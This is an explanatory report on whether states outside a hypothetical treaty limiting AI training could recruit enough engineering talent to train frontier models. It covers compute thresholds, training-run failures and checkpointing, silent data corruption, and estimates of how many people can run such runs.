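# Engineering Talent for Frontier AI Training, and Whether Haven States Can Attract It

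## What is an AI haven, and what would it need to train a frontier model?

An AI haven, by analogy with a tax haven, is a state outside an international agreement that limits AI training, where developers could carry out training that the agreement's members forbid. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, so there are no havens yet. But researchers have begun to draft such agreements, and any drafter must decide how to deal with countries that do not sign.

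The drafts focus on training because that is when a model acquires its abilities. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of numbers called parameters, which computers adjust little by little during training as the model processes text. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and call the total the model's training compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Using more compute also takes large numbers of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to find.

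### A draft agreement and the states outside it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts, article by article, a treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods.

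Under the draft, members would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. Many of those models are already public and cannot be recalled, but large modifications still need a lot of chips. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, for example for medicine or self-driving cars.

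Members would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, into declared and monitored sites within 120 days. They would restrict some research too, because better algorithms make any limit on compute less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year.

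They describe their numbers as best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also treats such an agreement as hypothetical. Existing laws that use compute thresholds are milder. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a possible "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties.

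States outside the agreement matter because they could catch up if only the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore denies non-members access to AI chips, backed by sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project. They compare it with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties and is widely considered a success. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, left and built them too. Four exceptions may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think even one would be too many for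 superintelligence.

They also expect nearly every state to join once the two largest AI powers have, and Finke thinks that likely too. In Finke's pessimistic case, the NATO states and China sign, but a state outside the agreement becomes a haven, buying enough chips to train at the limit and starting to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Finke recommends letting members withdraw at 4 months' notice so that they could stay ahead of the outsider. On that reasoning, a haven could cause an agreement to collapse well before it finished training anything, since a believable start might be enough to make members leave.

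A haven would be a state that stays outside a treaty and permits, or carries out, the training that members forbid. The developer might be a foreign company that has relocated or the state's own laboratory. Staying outside does not by itself make a state a haven. Taiwan, for example, is not a party to the nuclear treaty, yet it allows international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest the same for its chip industry, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

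The Gulf states are a useful test case because they have ambitious plans for chips and power, and because the emirate of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates has for years recruited AI engineers from abroad and published the models they built. This is not evidence that any Gulf government plans to host forbidden training, and there is no treaty for them to evade.

### What a training run involves

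Well before the main training run, engineers collect and filter text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and train many small models to choose a design and settings that will work at full size. In pretraining, the long first stage of the run, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. For each batch of text, the chips compute the model's predictions, measure the error, calculate how each parameter contributed to it, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. A single chip would take far too long, so thousands share the work in a cluster and exchange results over a fast network at every step. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent, partly with examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scored well.

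A rule of thumb gives the compute for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the steps just described. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. Reinforcement learning fits the rule less well because the model also uses compute to generate its attempts.

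The formula covers only the final training run, as do most published estimates. The research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute in the final run for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A haven with just enough chips for one final run would have none for the experiments needed to work out how to do it.

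### The treaty limit and the frontier

A frontier-scale run uses close to as much compute as the largest runs of its time. Since early 2025 that has meant more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass that mark. By July 2026 the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

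OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went further. Its training took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that relays figures from The New York Times. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training. The compute figures are outside estimates, since the leading companies seldom publish their own, and another 2026 run may have been as large or larger.

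The frontier is about a thousand times above the MIRI draft's limit. The hardware comparison below assumes a 90-day run on H100s that sustain a third of their rated speed. Prices use the draft's 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 chips, and power figures assume about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | H100s for 90 days | Cost of the chips | Power |
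|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Draft's cap on further training of older models | about 40 | $1.2 million | 0.06 MW |
| 10^24 | Draft's limit on any training run | about 400 | $12 million | 0.6 MW |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | about 1,200 | $37 million | 1.7 MW |
| 10^26 | Frontier scale, first passed by Grok 3 | about 40,000 | $1.2 billion | 55 MW |
| 10^27 | Slightly more than GPT-6 Astra | about 400,000 | $12 billion | 550 MW |

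OpenAI needed fewer chips than the last row implies because its chips were newer and faster. The figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close a thousandfold gap.

Training above the treaty limit is therefore very different from training at frontier scale, and the answer about talent depends on which one a haven needs to do. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, according to the MIRI draft, while only a few known runs had exceeded 10^26. A university group or a mid-sized company could afford 400 chips. The draft's cap on further training of older models is lower still, at 10^23 FLOP. A haven could download a strong open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and exceed that cap with a few dozen chips.

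It is less clear what a haven would gain by clearing only the lower bar. Members could go on running their existing models, many of which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A state that trained a new model at 3 × 10^24 would breach the limit and, with today's methods, get a weaker model than those members were using legally. That could change if algorithms kept improving threefold a year outside the agreement, because after about four years a run at 10^24 would match what takes 10^26 now. A breakthrough could change it sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold on its own. Otherwise, a haven that wanted to overtake the members would have to train at frontier scale.

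The compute needed to train a frontier model also keeps rising. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For its analysis of how long training runs last, Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute at publication, so the threshold is not a fixed number. If an agreement worked, its members would stop raising the threshold, and a haven would have a fixed amount of compute to reach.

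### Chips, power and people

Whichever bar it aims for, a haven needs chips, the power to run them, and people who can use them to train a model. At the top end, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Chips and power use on that scale are hard to hide, which is why the MIRI draft relies on tracking chips and monitoring power consumption.

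Skilled people are harder to count and can fly to another country. The draft also depends on their scarcity. Scher and colleagues argue that members could verify a ban on research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. If they are right, a haven might also struggle to find the people it needs.

Whether it does depends on which input is the binding constraint, meaning the one that limits output even when there is more of the others. A baker with flour and yeast for a hundred loaves but an oven that holds twenty is limited by the oven. More flour changes nothing, while a second oven doubles the batch. With enough ovens, flour becomes the constraint instead. A state with 40,000 chips but power for only 10,000 is short of power. A state that has the chips and the power, but whose engineers have never kept more than a thousand chips working together, may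 be short of people.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a haven can partly compensate for weak engineering by buying more chips. Suppose an inexperienced team gets half as much useful work out of each chip as an expert one. At the treaty limit, it can make up the difference with about 400 more H100s for about $12 million, a small sum for a government. At 10^26 FLOP, the same inefficiency would require 40,000 extra chips, costing $1.2 billion and drawing another 55 megawatts, and under the MIRI draft the members would be trying to stop those chips from arriving. Extra chips also don't help a team that can't diagnose why its run fails.

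If a data centre takes between 4 and 12 months to build, a haven that starts hiring when construction begins has that long to assemble a team that can use it. If hiring takes longer, expensive chips will sit idle.

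## What do engineers do to keep a frontier training run going?

Chips also sit idle whenever a run stops, and large runs stop several times a day. During pretraining, chips normally can't begin the next step until all of them have exchanged results, so one failed chip can halt the whole job. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days. Meta had planned only 47 of them, for maintenance and changes to the setup. Much of the engineers' work is making these stops rarer and shorter. A smaller part, which takes more skill, is noticing when a run has gone wrong without stopping.

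### Test runs before the launch

Engineers prepare for a frontier run by training small models and extrapolating from them, because a full-size rehearsal would cost as much as the run. Meta's researchers trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP each, and fitted curves that relate a model's size and data to its loss, the prediction error that training reduces. From these curves they estimated that the best use of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be to train a model of about 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. Their largest test used almost 4,000 times less compute than the real run. The MIRI draft would require no permission for runs below about the size of that test, so a haven's engineers might do much of this preparation in a member state before they left, unless the draft's limits on research prevented it.

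Some faults appear only at scale, so small tests miss them. In 2025 five companies collaborated on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips that trained Solar Open, a South Korean model with 102 billion parameters. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a storage bottleneck that appeared when the job ran on 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. The companies found the cause only by pooling their monitoring data. In the same project, the job took more than eight hours to start because processes were competing for access to the training data. Small tests can also miss learning problems. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research report, describes a flaw in a large model's design that did not occur in smaller models and surfaced only after 25,000 steps.

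OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5 about a year before the training run started. Preparation for the very large model, which was released in early 2025, included several "very large de-risking runs", according to a team member quoted in Lockwood's notes on a video OpenAI published that April. The team still started the run with a long list of unresolved problems, so someone had to decide which of them could wait.

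### Splitting the model across chips

One chip can't hold a large model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs memory for the optimizer, the software that works out how far to adjust each parameter. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts this at about six times the memory of the parameters. At that rate, the parameters and optimizer for a single copy of Llama 3 405B need about 70 H100s before the model processes any text.

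Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work among chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips each compute part of the same matrix multiplication. They exchange partial results many times per step, so they usually sit in one server, which typically holds eight chips connected by very fast links. In pipeline parallelism, different groups of chips hold different layers, the successive stages of the model's calculation, and a batch of text passes from one group to the next.

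In data parallelism, the cluster holds many full copies of the model. Each copy processes different text, and the cluster combines their corrections at the end of each step. Many recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Engineers can also split these models by putting different experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism.

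For most of the Llama 3 run, Meta split each matrix 8 ways and the layers 16 ways, so one copy of the model took 128 chips. It ran 128 copies in parallel, using 16,384 chips. When it switched to very long texts late in the run, it cut the number of copies to 8 and also split each text 16 ways.

Engineers have to lay out a training run to suit the network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings, where a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building and sends only the end-of-step exchange between buildings. OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5 over several clusters because no single one was big enough.

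The better a team does this work, the more of the chips' rated speed it gets. Meta reached 38 to 43% with Llama 3. The Microsoft team reached 21% with a 200-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 2,048 newly released chips. The two models differ too much for a clean comparison, but the gap suggests that even strong engineers can get half as much of the rated speed from unfamiliar hardware, which would double the number of chips a haven needs.

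Saving the model puts sudden loads on storage, and Meta's storage system for Llama 3 ran on 7,500 servers. When thousands of chips pause together, the data centre's power use can change by tens of megawatts within moments. Meta described this as an unsolved problem for larger future runs.

### Checkpoints, restarts and the arithmetic of failure

The standard defence against failures is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in training. After a failure, engineers or their software find the faulty server, swap in a spare, reconnect the chips, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Frequent saving wastes time on saves, and infrequent saving leaves more work to repeat. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) re-derives a rule for the best interval that Young published in 1974 and Daly later refined. Let C be the time training pauses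 for each save, T the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so

share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The first term shrinks as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

best interval T = √(2 × C × M), with a loss of √(2C/M)

The Ling-1T team used the same reasoning to set a 48-minute interval between saves for its trillion-parameter model, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). That interval would suit, for example, a run in which each save takes one minute and a failure occurs every 19 hours.

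Llama 3's training run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours for the same run because they also count planned stops. If each chip fails equally often in a bigger cluster, doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements that support this for jobs on more than 32 GPUs. The table applies Llama 3's rate to four cluster sizes.

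| H100s | Corresponds to | Mean time between failures | Time lost with a 1-minute save (best interval) | Time lost with a 5-second save (best interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Draft's limit on any training run, over 90 days | 5.3 days | 1.6% (2 hours) | 0.5% (36 minutes) |
| 16,384 | Llama 3 405B | 3.1 hours | 10% (19 minutes) | 3% (6 minutes) |
| 40,000 | 10^26 FLOP over 90 days | 76 minutes | 16% (12 minutes) | 5% (4 minutes) |
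| 100,000 | Roughly the chip count for GPT-6 Astra | 30 minutes | 26% (8 minutes) | 7% (2 minutes) |

Engineers cut the pause from a minute to a few seconds by doing most of the copying in the background while training continues. C includes only the pause. Wan and colleagues' system can save at every step with an overhead below 0.9%.

The table leaves out restart time, which matters more on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 98,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. Connecting the chips took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000, and the first step after a restart could take minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step. With a failure every 30 minutes, a 10-minute restart takes up a third of the cluster's time, on top of the losses in the table. Goodput, the share of time that produces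 lasting progress, would then be about 60% with five-second saves and 40% with one-minute saves.

Meta's own figures at that scale were worse. Failures came every 18 minutes, leaving 8 minutes of training between restarts, a goodput of 44%. Its engineers built a system in which only the copy of the model that contains the failed chip restarts, while the other copies keep training and it catches up later. This raised the goodput to 80%. They also had to write a new communication system, because the standard one can't add or drop chips during a run. The team checked the effect on model quality at only 256 GPUs and extrapolated from there.

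Failure rates also differ a lot between clusters. An earlier Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean one interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but the larger job failed nearly three times as often. The Llama 3 rate gives a closer estimate at small scale. It implies one failure every 4.2 days for the Solar Open cluster, which had 17 failures in 55 days, or one every 3.2 days.

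Failures can be far more frequent on new hardware. Microsoft's jobs on more than 1,440 of its new chips ran for a median of 2.67 hours before failing, compared with about 35 hours at the Llama 3 failure rate. Microsoft brought this under control within months, partly by testing every server before assigning it to a job. By July 2025, a job on 2,048 chips had run for more than 79 hours without stopping. The developers of BlueLM, a Chinese model family, cut their daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). They also excluded previously failed machines from large runs, even after repair.

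### How much still needs a person

The best record of this work being done largely by hand is the 114-page logbook that on-call engineers kept for OPT-175B, which Meta trained between November 2021 and January 2022 on 992 A100s, the chip that preceded the H100. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. In a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad servers, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. They cycled out more than 100 servers in two months. Lockwood estimates that the cluster did useful work only 52 to 59% of the time.

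OPT-175B used 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the MIRI draft's limit, so the draft would allow a run of that size with approval. Training OPT-175B kept a team at Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, on call through Christmas.

By the time of Llama 3, software had taken over most of that work. Meta needed significant manual intervention for three of the 419 unplanned interruptions. Around 78% of the interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems, mostly in the GPUs, and a program can usually recognise a dead GPU. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reports 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Meta has since built a tool that traces a stalled job to the server responsible. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

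Software left more failures unfixed in the less well-equipped Solar Open project. Automatic retries got the job running again in 4 of 12 sequences, against a 12.5% success rate for manual recovery, and cut the median downtime from 3.3 hours to 1.9. The sample is small, and operators may have been left with the harder cases. *From Detection to Recovery* attributes the limits of automatic retries to structural faults that they can't fix.

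Slow machines are harder to detect than failed ones. Because every chip waits for the slowest, one slow server can hold back thousands of GPUs without producing an error message. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. In the Solar Open cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Some of them had become slow, which operators noticed only when they compared speeds across sessions.

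### Watching the loss curve

Once a run is under way, engineers spend much of their time watching the loss, which should fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If it jumps, flattens or turns into "not a number" (the result of an invalid calculation), something has gone wrong, but the loss alone doesn't show what. A chip may be faulty, the software may have a bug, or the learning setup may be flawed, for instance because it makes too large an adjustment at each step.

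OPT-175B's loss diverged repeatedly. The run recovered when engineers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Because the trouble began before it showed in the loss, they chose a checkpoint where other internal signals were still healthy. They also tried a different optimizer mid-run, but progress stalled and they switched back. Llama 3, trained with a better-tested recipe, had few loss spikes and needed no such interventions.

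Identical symptoms can have different causes. Wan and colleagues sorted a month of incidents in ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs:

| Symptom | Caused by infrastructure | Caused by the team's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Job hangs | 21 | 5 |
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 |
| "Not a number" results | 3 | 1 |

Engineers also change the code during the run. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs restarted 28 times in ten days, partly because of failures and partly because engineers were trying out improvements. If a job breaks right after a restart with new code, the cause may be either the code or a machine. ByteDance goes back to the old code, removes every suspect machine at once, including some healthy ones, and looks for the exact cause later. This is a good way to keep a cluster busy, but it requires enough spare machines.

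Faults in the learning setup take the longest to find. The Microsoft team lists three from its runs. A numerical bug took 4 days to diagnose, an unsuitable pair of training settings took 11, and poorly chosen starting values for the model's parameters took 14. By the time the team noticed the third problem, it had lost 15 days of training. All three happened on new hardware, which slowed the diagnosis because the engineers could not rule out the chips.

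Experience also helps engineers judge when to leave a run alone. A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that when something in the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Another compared interpreting the noisy signals to "reading tea leaves", according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the same video. Stopping a 100,000-chip job for a false alarm is expensive, and so is letting a real fault run for a week.

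### The bug that looked like several

The GPT-4.5 run also produced the best-known example of a misleading fault. The team faced several problems at once, with seemingly unrelated symptoms. One was a crash that happened only once in every hundred or thousand steps, which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, called "very easy to dismiss". The engineers listed possible causes and voted on them, and the correct one got the fewest votes.

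It was a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library most AI developers use. OpenAI had written its own fast code for nearly all the heavy calculations and used PyTorch's standard functions only in a few corner cases. On rare combinations of data, the fallback followed a code path that hardly any other user reached and read the wrong part of memory, as Timewell explains. The team had suspected its own, more complicated code. One engineer went through the code paths line by line, found the error and fixed it, and the other outstanding bugs disappeared.

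The engineers solved the problem because they refused to tolerate a crash that the run could easily have survived, and were patient enough to read code that was unlikely to be at fault. A checklist would not have helped much, since any sensible one would have put simple addition in a mature library near the bottom. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says the fault had been causing silent errors in the calculations. These accounts agree on the main points, but they are second-hand reports of a video in which a company described its own success.

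### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The cause is usually a defect that shows up only under certain conditions, such as during a particular type of calculation or after the chip has been under stress for a long time. In a synchronised run, the copies of the model pool their corrections at every step, so one corrupted value can spread to every copy.

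Silent data corruption is rare on any one chip but routine in a big cluster. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that it could affect training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). It caused six of the unplanned interruptions in Llama 3's training, or 1.4%. In Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs, corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5%. The categories don't match exactly, and Meta may also have become better at detecting corruption.

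Those 37 interruptions came from just seven servers, and each took between several hours and several days to trace. Salpekar and colleagues write that automation dealt well with most other kinds of failure in that job, but these often needed people. In one case, engineers found that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped to enormous values. They worked out which server had held those parameters and confirmed with diagnostic tools that it was faulty. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a machine that was corrupting data, because the error did not reappear reliably.

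The loss curve doesn't reliably reveal this kind of fault. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which used real defective servers, found that the loss could stay about the same while the model's parameters drifted away from their correct values. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that the same class of fault can either leave the loss looking normal or wreck the run, depending on which server is faulty and where in the chip the defect is. A large jump in the loss may also be harmless. *TrainSDC* notes that some errors fade as training continues, while others that look small at first bias all later updates.

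An engineer who suspects corruption has to decide whether to stop, which machine to remove, and how many hours or days of training to throw away. No threshold on the loss can settle these questions, but tools are improving. Meta now runs the same training steps repeatedly on single servers, with all sources of randomness turned off, and looks for servers whose results differ. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) showed that a program can flag suspicious updates and recompute the latest step. This effectively limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Those models are a few hundredths of a percent of the size of the one in which Meta found its 32 bad values, so it is too early to say that recomputing would work there. Recomputing also helps only with intermittent faults, because a chip that makes the same mistake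 every time would repeat it.

### Which tasks written procedures cover

| Task | Covered by written procedures or software | Rests on experience |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Fitting curves to small models | Guessing which results will fail at full size, and which known bugs can wait |
| Splitting the model | Standard layouts for familiar models and chips | Retuning for a new chip, network or model design |
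| Checkpoints and restarts | The interval formula, spare servers, automatic restarts | Redesigning the system when restarts become too slow, near 100,000 chips |
| Hardware faults | Error codes that come with a set response | Machines that slow down without an error |
| Loss curve | Alarms, going back to a checkpoint, lowering the learning rate | Telling a real problem from noise, and a bad setup from a bad chip |
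| Silent corruption | Comparing servers, recomputing a step | Suspecting it at all, and deciding how much work to discard |

The material in the middle column is easy to learn. Nvidia's driver reports a numbered code for many GPU faults, and the code determines whether the fix is to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government laboratory, teaches a course on pretraining for people who know supercomputers but are new to language models. The course covers failures, checkpointing and automatic restarts, and gives practical advice from runs on the laboratory's own machines. Microsoft has published the source code of its system.

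The boundary between the columns also moves. Engineers did about a third of OPT-175B's hardware restarts by hand, whereas less than 1% of Llama 3's interruptions needed much human attention. OpenAI says it could now retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people than it first took. But each jump in scale and each new generation of chips brings faults that no existing procedure covers. The GPT-4.5 team saw far more failures early in its run than later, once it understood the new hardware. Tootoonchian said the run was at the edge of what OpenAI's systems could keep up with, and that he most wanted better fault tolerance for the next tenfold increase in scale.

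A haven training at the treaty limit, on a few hundred chips of a type that others have used for years, would need almost only the work in the middle column. It would have a hardware failure about every five days and could handle each one slowly. At 10^26 FLOP and above, it would also need the work in the right-hand column, and more of it if treaty members refused to sell it familiar chips.

Even the published knowledge has gaps. Engineers have described many methods for surviving a failure, but according to *FailBench* (2026), no published study had compared them on the same cluster with the same faults. A new team could copy any of these methods but would still have to test which one suits its machines.

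## How many people and teams can run frontier training?

Published estimates of how many people can run frontier training range from five to tens of thousands because they cover different groups. Some include only the leaders whom a company would trust with a billion-dollar cluster. Others cover the operators on shift during one run, the staff of whole laboratories, or everyone who knows enough to learn the work.

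### Estimates for the whole field

David Luan gave the narrowest well-documented estimate. He led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later led Google's work on large language models. Heath asked him in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 podcast interview for The Verge, how many people could conceive and train a frontier model. Luan, who then ran an Amazon research lab, said he would trust "sub-150" people with a giant amount of compute. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150. He agreed with Heath that the total was still under 1,000.

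Luan was judging whom he would trust, not how many people could do the job if someone gave them the chips. His count may well miss Chinese engineers, since he has spent his career in American companies and said in the same interview that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the world. He also had an interest in a low number. Amazon had brought in Luan and most of the technical team from his startup, Adept, a year earlier, and he defended the high price of such people as rational because there are so few of them. The companies paying that price seem to agree with him, which is some evidence that such people are scarce, if not that his exact figure is right.

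Another much-repeated figure comes from Naveen Rao, then vice-president of AI at the software company Databricks. Blaze Media's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* quotes him as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models, but gives no source. Rao's documented answer, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), is looser. Asked whether he would put the number of researchers who can build a new frontier model under 1,000, he said, "Yeah."

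So The Verge's interviewers proposed the round number of 1,000 as a ceiling, and Luan and Rao accepted it. That is weaker evidence than if the two experts had arrived at it separately. Rao also had reasons to stress scarcity. Databricks was competing for these people with seven companies he named (OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft), and it was raising $10 billion, mostly so that employees could sell their shares.

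More usefully, Rao distinguished infrastructure talent from AI talent. He said that making a model larger takes more "infrastructure talent" than AI talent, and he saw the number of infrastructure jobs growing. He expected only the top researchers to stay scarce, and compared finding one to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. Much of splitting models across chips and recovering from failures is infrastructure work.

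Rao also gave an example of how much individuals differ. A programmer from one of his earlier startups had moved to OpenAI, and Rao guessed that the man's code had saved the company $4 billion in the cost of running models. The figure was offhand, but that programmer counts the same as a new graduate in any headcount.

Scher and colleagues arrive at far larger numbers because they are estimating how many people a ban on AI research would have to cover. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that, on a wider definition, tens of thousands of people have relevant skills. They are unlikely to have inflated these estimates, since their case would be stronger if inspectors had fewer people to track. But many of the people they include have never worked on a large training run. A ban would need to cover a researcher who invents better algorithms on a few dozen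 chips, for example, though that researcher may be little help in fixing a stalled job on 100,000 chips.

### The size of one team

Google and its engineers have provided headcounts for three Gemini models, and the largest headcount is more than 200 times the smallest. The 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 contributors. Lists like this credit people for work on data, testing and products as well as pretraining, and companies can add names freely. The list is therefore a fair guide to how many people worked on the model, but a poor guide to how many were indispensable.

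The middle figure comes from Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Gemini 3, in the podcast *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (Turck, 2025). *Inside Gemini 3*, TeamDay's summary of the interview, quotes him as saying that "maybe 150-200 people" work on pretraining day to day. The figure covers data, model design, infrastructure and evaluation, but not post-training. Borgeaud called coordinating these people quite complicated. He also said that his team often chooses a simpler version of an idea over the best-performing one, because it can take on only a limited amount of complexity.

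The smallest figure, five, comes from Vlad Feinberg, who leads an area of pretraining at Google DeepMind. In Peterman's June 2026 podcast *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*, he said that "probably" five people had shared the rotation that kept the training run for Gemini 2.0 Flash going for 40 days. Flash is a smaller and faster model in the Gemini 2.0 series, but a remark since attributed to Feinberg is that five people could handle the pretraining of Gemini 2.0. The people on the rotation handed the job over daily between Paris and Mountain View, California. They made sure that the software feeding data to the chips did not slow the run, and they had to fix any gaps they found in the data quickly. Feinberg said they did not sleep much.

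Five people is close to the minimum for this work. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A team of five has almost no slack for illness or nights when a problem needs two people. The Flash team used the nine-hour time difference between its offices to cover part of the night, which a haven with a single site could not do. The 10^26 run in the hardware comparison above would last 90 days, more than twice as long as the Flash team's run.

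The five operators also relied on many people who were not on the rotation. Flash 2.0 was the first Flash model to use a mixture-of-experts design, and Google's engineers had worried that such a model would respond too slowly for Search. One of Feinberg's engineers and colleagues elsewhere in Google, including some in Israel, solved this by placing different layers on different chips, so that the experts in a layer could stay together. Another part of the work was distillation, which means training a smaller model on a large model's outputs. Google has rebuilt its distillation software three or four times, and Feinberg said one rewrite took about four months.

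OpenAI's figures show the same gap between doing something first and doing it again. GPT-4 took hundreds of people. In OpenAI's video about GPT-4.5, a member of the team estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. Those people would be OpenAI engineers who already knew which design worked and had the company's software, data and clusters, and they would be repeating a model from 2023. Ten outsiders could not expect to match them. OpenAI also had an interest in sounding efficient, and nobody has tested the estimate.

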